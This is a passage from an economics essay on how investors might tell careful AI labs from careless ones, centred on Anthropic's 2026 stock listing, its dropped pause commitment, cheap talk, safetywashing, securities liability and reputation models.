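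Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before its stock market listing. Anthropic is suing over the damage, so its figure may be on the high side. An appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In August, a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, and Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

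The refusal also won Anthropic customers. More than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the first week of March, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had agreed to replace Anthropic in classified work, and one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose 775% in a day (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear. If refusing turns out to be profitable, careless labs may copy it next time. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on a million sign-ups a day, and what a choice reveals about a lab depends on the costs the lab expected at the time.

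A careful lab and a careless one would lose about the same revenue by refusing a particular use of their models, but founders who object to that use have less to lose overall. Suppose refusing to supply models for autonomous weapons costs any lab 5 units of revenue, and some founders would pay 4.5 to keep their models out of such weapons. Their net loss is 0.5, while founders without that objection lose the full 5. A refusal is then strong evidence that the founders have scruples.

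Words of support are much easier for a careless lab to copy. Critics noted in an earlier Fortune article (2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had backed Anthropic's stand before OpenAI signed its own deal. This does not show that OpenAI is careless, since a lab can find the Pentagon's terms acceptable and still test its models thoroughly.

Scruples about weapons and surveillance are also only indirect evidence about the chance of a serious incident, because a company could hold them sincerely and still secure its models badly. Anthropic gave two reasons for refusing: AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The first reason concerns the kind of safety investors would pay for, but the second mostly does not.

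Suppose the refusal made investors 10 percentage points more confident that Anthropic was careful. If careful labs are worth 4% more, as in the example, this would have added about $3.9 billion at the company's May valuation of $965 billion. That might roughly cover a loss in the low billions, but not a much larger one.

The costs may also continue. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic expects to keep speaking out anyway. An investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was careful and still pay less for its shares, because shareholders bear the cost of the signal.

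### Safety staff and spending

A large safety budget is a weak signal of care, because a dollar of safety spending costs a careless lab as much as a careful one. If investors could see that a lab had spent $3 billion on precautions that worked, they would pay for the lower risk directly and would not need a signal. Usually they can see at most a budget or the size of a team, and a careless lab can match either by counting ordinary engineering as safety work. A promise of future spending is even weaker, because labs have dropped safety promises before.

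If investors paid more for labs with large safety teams, labs would have a reason to enlarge the teams without making their models safer. Rosenstock gives the example of a colonial government that offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras.

Who a lab employs may be more informative than how many people it employs. Safety researchers can see much of what happens inside a lab, and some would refuse to work at one they considered reckless. A careless lab would have to pay them more to stay, but it could afford to, because passing as careful is worth $4 billion in the example, or $8 million for each of 500 researchers. The lab would be deterred only if most of them would turn down even that much.

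Staff who own shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet about problems. According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its program for donating shares, and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. An employee who criticized the company before then could reduce both their own wealth and the value of their pledge to charity. One who resigned and spoke out anyway would be more credible for having risked that loss.

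### Governance that limits shareholders

Investors might also take Anthropic's unusual governance as a sign of care. As a public benefit corporation, it has a duty to weigh other interests against profit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has power over the board, and the founders have a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

Founder control alone doesn't distinguish a careful lab, because founders like being in charge and a careless one would happily copy the arrangement. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that 41% of companies that went public in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Such structures usually let founders keep most of the votes.

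Investors haven't usually lost by accepting it, either. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with several classes of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4. This may only mean that founders of the most promising companies can insist on control.

The trust is more unusual, and it could work by making the lab more careful rather than by revealing that it already is. Suppose a trust would force an otherwise careless lab to take care with probability p. Investors who know this pay 95 + 4p for the lab, and its owners expect to spend 3p on care, so they keep

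95 + 4p − 3p = 95 + p.

Even careless owners gain from setting up such a trust, because investors pay them for the care it makes them take. The trust therefore doesn't show that the owners were already careful, but it does make the lab safer. Economists call this a commitment device, as opposed to a signal that only helps investors tell careful labs from careless ones.

The value of Anthropic's trust therefore depends on how likely it is to make the company more careful. The trust's right to elect directors does not expire, but its four current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz sees the trust as a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

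The founders' special share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them leave. Until then, an investor who wants to know how careful Anthropic will be has to judge the founders' character, which is hard to observe. The directors' duty to balance profit against other interests helps them defend spending on precautions, but it doesn't set an amount.

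Analysts consider governance when they assess Anthropic. Before the filing became public, PitchBook scored the company's governance at 8.0 out of 10 but thought the filing could move the score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5, the widest range on its scorecard. Among other things, it was unsure whether the founders would have control. But PitchBook was judging Anthropic's legal structure more than its safety.

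Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. If the pledges were binding, they could be a strong signal of the founders' motives, because they would be a much larger sacrifice for founders who mainly wanted to be rich than for those who wanted to give the money away in any case. But Anthropic's prospectus, according to Canelakes, describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled the timing or the recipients. A selfish founder could make the same pledge at little cost, because he could revoke it before giving any shares away.

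Keeping the pledge would also weaken the signal that Leland and Pyle described. The founders' combined stake would fall from about 10% to about 2%, so they would lose much less if an incident hurt the share price.

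## Cheap talk and how it can crowd out real safety work

A pledge that its maker can revoke is close to cheap talk, a statement that takes no money or effort to make and carries no penalty if false. Much of what labs tell investors about safety is cheap talk, including most of their promises about future models. People still learn a lot from cheap talk when the speaker has no reason to mislead them. A stranger at a railway station, for example, will usually name the right platform. A lab that is selling shares does have a reason to mislead, because it gains if investors overrate its safety.

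### What a free statement can tell investors

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey to a listener who wants something slightly different. The speaker knows a fact and sends a message about it. The listener knows what the speaker wants, interprets the message accordingly, and makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, the speaker reports only a range in which the fact lies, and talk is more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

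In an example adapted from theirs, a large investor controls a lab's security budget and wants to spend exactly what a repair needs. The managers know that amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $10 billion, but they would like $1 billion more for comfort. If the investor paid whatever they asked for, they would ask for $1 billion too much. An investor who expected this would subtract $1 billion, so the managers would ask for $2 billion too much, and the investor would soon be unable to learn anything from exact figures.

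Two vague reports remain credible, "less than 3" and "more than 3". The investor budgets 1.5 after the lower report and 6.5 after the higher one, the midpoints of the two ranges. Managers who need exactly 3 would like 4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so they are indifferent between them. Managers who need less than 3 prefer 1.5 and those who need more prefer 6.5, so nobody gains by lying.

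| Extra money the managers want | What they can credibly report |
|---|---|
| 0 | The exact amount |
| 0.2 | One of 5 ranges |
| 0.5 | One of 3 ranges |
| 1 | One of 2 ranges |
| 2.5 or more | Nothing |

If the managers want b more than the investor does, the number of ranges is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N − 1)b < 10. (This assumes that both sides mind a budgeting error in proportion to its square.)

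These managers want a bigger budget when the repair costs more, so their wishes depend partly on the truth, whereas the owners of a lab for sale want the highest price whatever the truth is. Lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* describe two extremes. Full honesty is possible if speaker and listener want the same thing, but if one side's gain is the other's loss, talk is "babbling", which listeners may as well ignore. A share sale is close to the second extreme, because every extra dollar for the seller comes from the buyer.

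In the worked example, suppose investors paid 99 for any lab that said "we are safe" and 95 for any other. Every careless lab would then say it. If half of all labs were careless, investors would be paying 99 for labs worth 97 on average, so they would stop believing the claim and pay 97 for every lab. Labs would probably keep making the claim, because investors might take silence as an admission of carelessness.

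A lab's claim to be careful can be informative if a careless lab has a reason not to make it. Suppose some investors want a lab that releases models quickly and others want one that holds back when tests go badly. A lab that plans to hold back might prefer shareholders who won't complain about lost revenue, while a lab that plans to rush might prefer those who want quick releases. Each would then gain by describing itself honestly. Such an incentive is less likely at a lab like Anthropic, whose founders hold most of the votes and have little to fear from impatient shareholders.

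### How empty claims displace care

Empty claims would do little harm if every investor ignored them, but suppose some investors believe them. Suppose also that a careful lab can prove its care through an inspection that costs 0.5. With that proof, the lab sells for 99, and its owners keep 95.5 after paying for care and the inspection. This is more than the 95 that careless owners keep, so the owners take care.

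Now suppose investors who control a share g of the money take a bare claim at face value, which raises the price of any lab that makes it by 4g. Owners who merely claim to be careful keep 95 + 4g. If g is above 12.5%, this is more than 95.5, and the owners do better by dropping both the inspection and the care. Critics call this kind of substitution safetywashing, which means presenting work or promises as safety when they do little to reduce risk.

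Skeptical investors could limit the damage by betting against overpriced labs. But in the example, they would gain at most 4% on a share whose price often moves more than that for other reasons, so few of them would bother.

Talk can also pull real effort toward whatever is easiest to show. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). If an employer can measure only some of an employee's tasks and bases pay on those, the employee will neglect the rest. For example, teachers who earn bonuses for test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do better to pay a flat wage than to reward only what it can measure.

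Suppose a careful lab has 100 people running tests that it publishes and 200 people monitoring its internal models, work that outsiders cannot see. If investors reward published tests, the lab might move 100 people from monitoring to testing. The extra tests lower the chance of an incident by only 1 percentage point, because the lab was already running the most useful ones. The lost monitoring raises it by 3 points. The lab now publishes twice as many tests, but its chance of an incident has risen from 2% to 4%.

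Even a published test may measure something other than safety. Richard Ren and colleagues found in a 2024 paper on safetywashing that models' scores on many safety benchmarks rise with their general ability. A lab can therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

The effect Holmström and Milgrom describe depends on the tasks competing for the same people. If publishing a report makes a lab examine its own systems more closely, it can increase both visible and hidden work. Anthropic (2026) says that writing an early version of its risk reports in May 2025 improved its understanding of the risks.

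### When nobody believes a true warning

Empty or exaggerated claims also make listeners doubt true ones. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, studies this problem between two competing labs. Each lab has a private warning system, and then decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab. A lab that receives a warning may suspect its rival of exaggerating the risk to slow it down.

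In the model, the two labs can get stuck acting only on extreme evidence because each fears losing its place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. A lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can also damage trust in all the evidence the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence for itself.

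A simple calculation with Bayes' rule shows that a little suspicion makes a warning much less credible. Suppose a rival thinks a danger has a 20% chance of being real. Honest labs warn only if it is real, while manipulative labs always warn.

| Share of labs that are honest | Rival's belief in the danger after a warning |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 0% | 20% |

If one lab in ten is manipulative, a rival that hears a true warning can be only 71% sure it is true. Investors have the same problem with reassurances. A careful lab that truthfully says it has fixed a flaw gets less credit if other labs have falsely said the same, and it may then decide the fix wasn't worth paying for.

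### Promises that other people enforce

Breaking a public promise may be costly even if making it was free, because staff may have joined and customers may have bought on the strength of it, and critics can quote it. In the example, a lab saves 3 by breaking a promise to take care. If exposure would cost it 10 in lost staff and customers, the lab does better to keep the promise as long as a breach has more than a 30% chance of being exposed. If outsiders learn of a breach only through an incident, which has a 10% chance at the careless lab, exposure would have to cost more than 30 to make keeping the promise worthwhile.

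Anthropic's experience supports part of this argument. The company introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for limiting catastrophic risks, in September 2023. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies had done so by early 2026, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had drawn on these frameworks. The effects on other companies and the law are public, but we have only Anthropic's word for the effect on its own engineers.

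Staff have also acted as enforcers, and a lab that has talked about extinction is easier for them to embarrass than one that never has. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on September 9, 2026 that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how his post went viral. Anthropic responded that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. On the day the company listed on the stock market, Coxon spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters.

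Critics can also use a company's stated beliefs to argue against it. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) considers the argument that a lab is justified in building dangerous technology because it can do so more safely than its competitors. So8res writes that a company with this belief has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice.

All these people can punish a lab only if they notice that it has broken a promise, and the promise must be precise enough for them to tell. A lab can also rewrite a promise before having to keep it.

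### What 16 companies did after promising the same thing

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made the same eight promises about AI to the White House, so their later conduct can be compared with the same commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each of which quotes the commitments word for word. One indicator is whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it.

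Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, for a total of 480 scores. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. They did not count press reports or leaks. They searched each company's main documents by hand and used an AI search tool to find others.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia.

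A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to report publicly, and a company may keep quiet about its defenses to avoid helping thieves. Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. Some of the companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models of their own, so the promise didn't fit them well.

The result on weight security is what we would expect if labs neglect whatever outsiders can't see, but a study that uses only public documents would give hidden work low scores even if the companies did it well. The study does show that investors could not find out whether the work was done well. Every company made the same promise, so investors could not use it to decide which one to trust, and nobody had set up a way to monitor what happened afterwards. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments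 be precise, fit the companies that make them, and include a way for the public to check them, such as a report six months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The early versions of Anthropic's policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of a certain kind of harm, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic would put stricter safeguards in place. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. On February 24, 2026, the same day the Pentagon gave the company three days to accept new terms, Anthropic published a third version that dropped the commitment to pause.

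Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. First, its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models arrived before such studies could finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for more powerful models might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which describes security against the most capable attackers as "currently not possible".

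A collective action problem underlies these reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

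Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. It promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a safety roadmap, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. It also said it would make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. Williams and Freund consider the reports and roadmap valuable, but point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, was harsher, saying the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*.

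The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote in the second version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. The two had always thought a pause unlikely, and they concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They would have liked more promises that didn't depend on competitors.

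They also explain how the old promise could have worked against safety. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. Rewarding published tests creates a similar problem, since the lab controls the measurement that determines what it has to do.

The episode shows investors that a safety promise can fail even if the company never breaks it. Anthropic changed the text before it faced the choice, and by July 8 it had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in a later version. An investor who bought shares partly because of a safety policy would have to reread it every month or two. But an investor who cared only about profit might have welcomed the February change, because a pause would have lost customers to competitors.

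### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI that improves itself and escapes human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

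The organizers said that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, and cited its decision in February to drop its commitment to pause, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

This accusation is cheap talk too. Signing took little effort, and some signatories have interests of their own. They include a co-founder of xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and people who want AI companies to share their models openly. But listeners can learn more from several speakers who want different things than from one. Researchers who want to stop advanced AI signed alongside "accelerationists" who want to build it as fast as possible. Accelerationists tend to dislike Anthropic's support for regulation, so the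 two groups may have signed for different reasons. Their agreement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic has many kinds of opponents than that its models are dangerous. Another signatory was Oliver Hart, who shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics with Holmström for work on contracts.

Anthropic defended itself ten days later. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, and added, "We remain true to our vision". The spokesperson did not address the individual charges, and a careless lab could have given the same reply.

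Most of the charges are that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its words. Investors can check some of them, such as the change to the pause commitment, by comparing two public documents. They can't check whether Anthropic is less safe than its competitors, which matters more for choosing between labs. A company that has made no safety pledges can't be accused of weakening them, so this kind of criticism falls hardest on the labs that have promised the most. If critics punish broken promises but ignore labs that never made any, labs will learn to promise less.

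### When false statements are illegal

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to communication in which speakers can keep quiet but cannot lie. Securities law moves some of a lab's statements away from cheap talk by penalizing false ones. A claim in a prospectus could therefore work as a costly signal and earn a truthful lab a better price.

In the United States, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable if the documents for a public share sale misstate or leave out an important fact. Buyers do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their loss up to the offering price, although the company can reduce this amount by proving that something else caused part of the fall in the share price. For statements in a blog post or an interview, investors usually have to show that the company lied or was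 reckless.

Even strict liability may deter too little if false claims are seldom discovered. Suppose a careless lab raises 20 by making a false factual claim that convinces investors it is careful. As in the earlier example, this gains its existing shareholders about 0.67. Investors discover the lie only if there is an incident, which has a 10% chance. The shares they bought for 20 are then worth about 11.8, so the company could owe them up to 8.2. Existing shareholders bear about 83% of that, because the new investors own the rest of the company. The expected cost to existing shareholders is therefore 0.69 if investors win every lawsuit, which is barely more than the gain, and 0.34 if they win half.

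Most safety talk is also too vague for a court to call false. Judges usually treat a phrase like "we take safety seriously" as puffery that no reasonable investor would rely on. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab's judgment that the risk from its models is "low" would probably count as an opinion.

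Regulators have had more success against "AI washing", or false claims about the use of AI. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a drive-through ordering system that needed human help with most orders. Prosecutors also charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with raising more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed purchases when human workers did.

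In each of these cases, investigators could find out whether software or a person had done the work. A claim that a model is unlikely to cause a disaster is much harder to disprove. The fines were also small compared with the sums at stake in a frontier lab's share sale.

Boeing is a closer precedent because the claim was about safety. After a 737 MAX crashed in 2018, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown. According to the SEC, Boeing already knew that a flight control system posed a continuing safety problem. A second 737 MAX crashed in 2019, and in 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges without admitting them. The case depended on internal records, which investigators examined only after people had died.

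The law therefore rewards a lab for making specific, checkable statements truthfully. A lab could state in its prospectus how many people monitor its internal models, or that it has disclosed every break-in by its models that it knows of. A careless lab would take a legal risk by making the same statements. But a careful lab takes some risk too, because it may be wrong about its own systems, so its lawyers will usually prefer vaguer wording.

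### Why the list of risks is so long

Anthropic's prospectus contains about 69,800 words on risks, roughly 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*. Reading them takes nearly five hours at 240 words a minute. The list of risks fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

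Brian Mulberry, a market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the American rules to Ortutay for making companies list their risks clearly. Anthropic, for example, told buyers that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Until February, it had promised to pause in that situation. A reader who compared the two documents would see what dropping that promise could mean.

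A company has strong reasons to list a risk in its prospectus whether or not the risk is likely. Omitting one can lead to a lawsuit, while an extra paragraph costs almost nothing. Warnings also protect the company because courts read optimistic statements together with the cautions around them, and a buyer who loses money will have trouble claiming that the company hid a risk the prospectus described. A list that covers everything from chemical weapons to staff turnover gives buyers little idea which dangers are likely.

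Legal risk can also discourage honest warnings outside the prospectus. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic warned that people who sue it could cite its public statements about the dangers of AI. According to Nolan, its chief executive has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. After a serious incident, a plaintiff's lawyer could quote that figure as proof that the company knew of the danger. The lawyer would have less evidence against a lab that had kept its worries private.

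Chakravorti objects that the list covers only how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders and leaves out most of how it could harm everyone else. For example, Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once and never mentions workers losing skills. Chakravorti proposes that the company publish a second document about risks to the public, and argues that some of those harms may eventually affect shareholders too.

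The law does push companies to disclose events that have already happened. A federal appeals court has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing problems with users' data as only possible when the companies allegedly knew they had already occurred. A lab that knows its models have broken into outside systems therefore takes a legal risk if it warns only that they "could" do so. A lab that never searched its records does not face the same risk, which gives careless labs another reason not to search them.

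## Reputation, liability and insurance when failures are rare

A court can punish a false claim about safety only after someone proves it false. Investors can simply stop buying a lab's shares once they no longer trust it. Most frontier labs need to raise money repeatedly, so this threat could keep them honest.

### A premium worth keeping

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep firms honest. In their model, no court enforces promises, managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them in the next period. A firm whose price only just covers its costs will still cheat, because it has no future profits to lose. Buyers expect this and pay only for the lowest quality. Firms stay honest only if buyers pay enough above the cost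 of producing high quality that the future profits lost by cheating are worth more than the one-time gain. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who thought goldsmiths earned high wages because people had to trust them with precious metals.

A safety premium can therefore do more than repay a lab for its precautions. If the premium exceeds their cost, the lab also has a reason to keep taking them when nobody is looking. The condition is

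d × V > S,

where d is the chance that investors discover the cheating, V is the present value of the future profits the lab would then lose, and S is what it saves by cheating.

Suppose that every year the same founders build and sell a lab like the one in the worked example. Investors who trust them pay 99 instead of 95, and care costs 3, so a good reputation earns the founders 1 a year. At an interest rate of 10%, those future profits are worth 10 today. As with the broken promise in the previous section, founders who skip care save 3 but risk losing 10, so they stay honest only if the chance of discovery is above 30%.

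*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), an early version of a 1983 article, derives the premium a seller needs. If high quality costs C more than minimum quality and the interest rate is r, the premium must be at least C + C × r/d.

| Chance that investors discover the cheating | Premium needed to keep the founders honest |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
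| 30% | 4 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 1% | 33 |

Investors will pay a premium of at most 4 for care, because that is all it is worth to them. If they learn about carelessness only from incidents, which happen 10% of the time at a careless lab, founders would need a premium of 6 to stay careful. Careful labs have incidents too, so if investors abandon any founders whose lab has one, honest founders will eventually lose their reputation through bad luck. This makes the reputation worth less to them and raises the premium they need to 7.5.

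Slow discovery has a similar effect. If cheating always comes to light after three years, the founders need a premium of about 4. If it takes ten years to come to light, they need 7.8. Shapiro gives safety features as an example of a quality that buyers may not be able to judge even after purchase.

Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, is more hopeful about markets where buyers judge quality imperfectly. Good firms end up with more customers because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in others. But this requires some customers of bad firms to notice a problem, and investors in a careless lab see little sign of one until it has an incident.

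A legal minimum standard would make reputation more effective, because labs would save less by cheating. If full precautions cost 3 and the law forced every lab to spend 2, cheating would save only 1. At a 10% chance of discovery, the profit founders need above the cost of care would fall from 3 to 1. This works only if an inspector can tell whether labs meet the standard.

### When winning matters more than reputation

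In a race, a lab may gain far more from cutting corners than it saves on precautions. Suppose skipping tests lets the founders release a model first and gain market share worth another 8. Cheating is then worth 11 to them and their reputation only 10, so they cheat even if investors are certain to find out.

A race can also make founders value their future reputation less. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance each year that investors' trust will stop mattering to them, perhaps because one lab has won and no longer needs outside money. The value of their reputation then falls from 10 to 1.75, and a premium of 4 would again fail to keep them honest, however good investors were at detecting cheating.

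Exposure can also drive away customers, so reputation should work best for a lab that sells to cautious customers, such as banks, and expects to keep selling to them for a long time.

Klein and Leffler add that assets with no use outside the firm also help keep it honest, since they lose their value when customers leave. A well-known brand is such an asset, but a lab's chips are not, because another company would buy them.

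### Fund managers who hide rare losses

Investment funds show how long a seller can profit from a hidden risk. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager named Oz with no talent for investing. Oz starts a fund with $100 million and sells options that each pay the buyer $1 million if an unlikely event occurs, such as an exceptional stock market rise. The event has a 10% chance each year, so each option sells for $100,000. Oz sells about 111 of them and puts all the money into government bills that yield 4%.

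Each year, there is a 90% chance that Oz owes nothing and the fund grows by 15.5% before fees, and a 10% chance that the fund loses almost everything. Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and if that happens, nobody discovers the trick. Oz charges the industry's usual fees, 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of any profit above a benchmark, and can expect to earn more than $19 million over the five years.

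The careless lab in the worked example has the same 59% chance of getting through five periods without a serious incident. Its owners also make a steady gain of 3, the amount they save on care, by running a risk that rarely becomes visible.

Withholding part of a manager's pay until the results are in does not solve the problem. An imitator who copies a talented manager's returns of 3% a year above the benchmark has a 74% chance of lasting ten years. Suppose investors demand a $10 million deposit, which a manager loses if the fund collapses. The imitator's expected loss is $2.6 million, and he collects a fee only if the fund survives, so posting the deposit is worthwhile if the fee is above about $3.4 million. But a talented manager could make an extra $3.4 million by investing the $10 million personally, and won't post the deposit for a smaller fee. Any deposit large enough to deter imitators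 who don't mind risk therefore deters talented managers too.

*Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that no pay scheme based only on past returns can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after a loss does not solve this unless managers also reveal what they hold and how they invest.

A deposit could separate careful AI labs from careless ones, even though no pay scheme can do this for fund managers. A deposit is more expensive for a talented fund manager, who could have earned more by investing the money. Skill at safety does not make a deposit more expensive, and a careful lab is less likely to lose it. Suppose the founders in the worked example set aside 37.5 and forfeit it to the new shareholders after an incident. Careless founders expect to lose 3.75 and careful ones 0.75, and the difference of 3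 covers the cost of care.

The deposit would have to stay in place for as long as carelessness could cause an incident. Care adds only 1 more to the lab's value than it costs, so the deposit is worthwhile only if tying up the money costs less than about 2.7% of the deposit per period. Founders who expect their lab to grow quickly would probably find the deposit too expensive.

Foster and Young also note that a manager who sincerely overrates their ability harms investors as much as a con artist does. A lab's staff could likewise build up a large hidden risk while believing their precautions work.

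### Four remedies in a laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues compared reputation with other remedies in an experiment with 936 students. Groups of four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Each buyer had an even chance of needing a cheap service, which cost the seller 2, or an expensive one, which cost 6. Only the seller learned which one the buyer needed. A buyer gained 10 from a sufficient service and nothing from an insufficient one. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6.

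The researchers varied four conditions, which gave 16 versions of the market. Under liability, sellers had to provide a sufficient service. Under verifiability, they could charge only for the service they had provided. With reputation, buyers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, buyers could choose among the four sellers. The table shows how much of the possible gain from trade each group achieved.

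| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reputation or competition | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 72% | 30% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 92% | 34% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 96% | 46% | 93% |

Liability worked, but verifiability made almost no difference without competition, although standard theory predicts that either rule should be enough on its own. Sellers could have set prices that made both services equally profitable, but the cheap one was nearly always more profitable.

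Reputation made buyers more trusting but did not make sellers more honest. With neither rule in place, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63%, but sellers gave the cheap service to 56% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, compared with 53% without reputation. Competition lowered prices and increased trade but did not reduce cheating either. Even without any of the four remedies, 27% of sellers provided the right service in every round.

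These results are discouraging for reputation among AI labs, because buyers in the experiment found out immediately when a service had failed, and investors usually don't. However, each buyer knew only their own experience, while news about a lab can reach every investor. Dulleck and colleagues cite other experiments in which reputation had a large effect, but buyers in those experiments always detected cheating.

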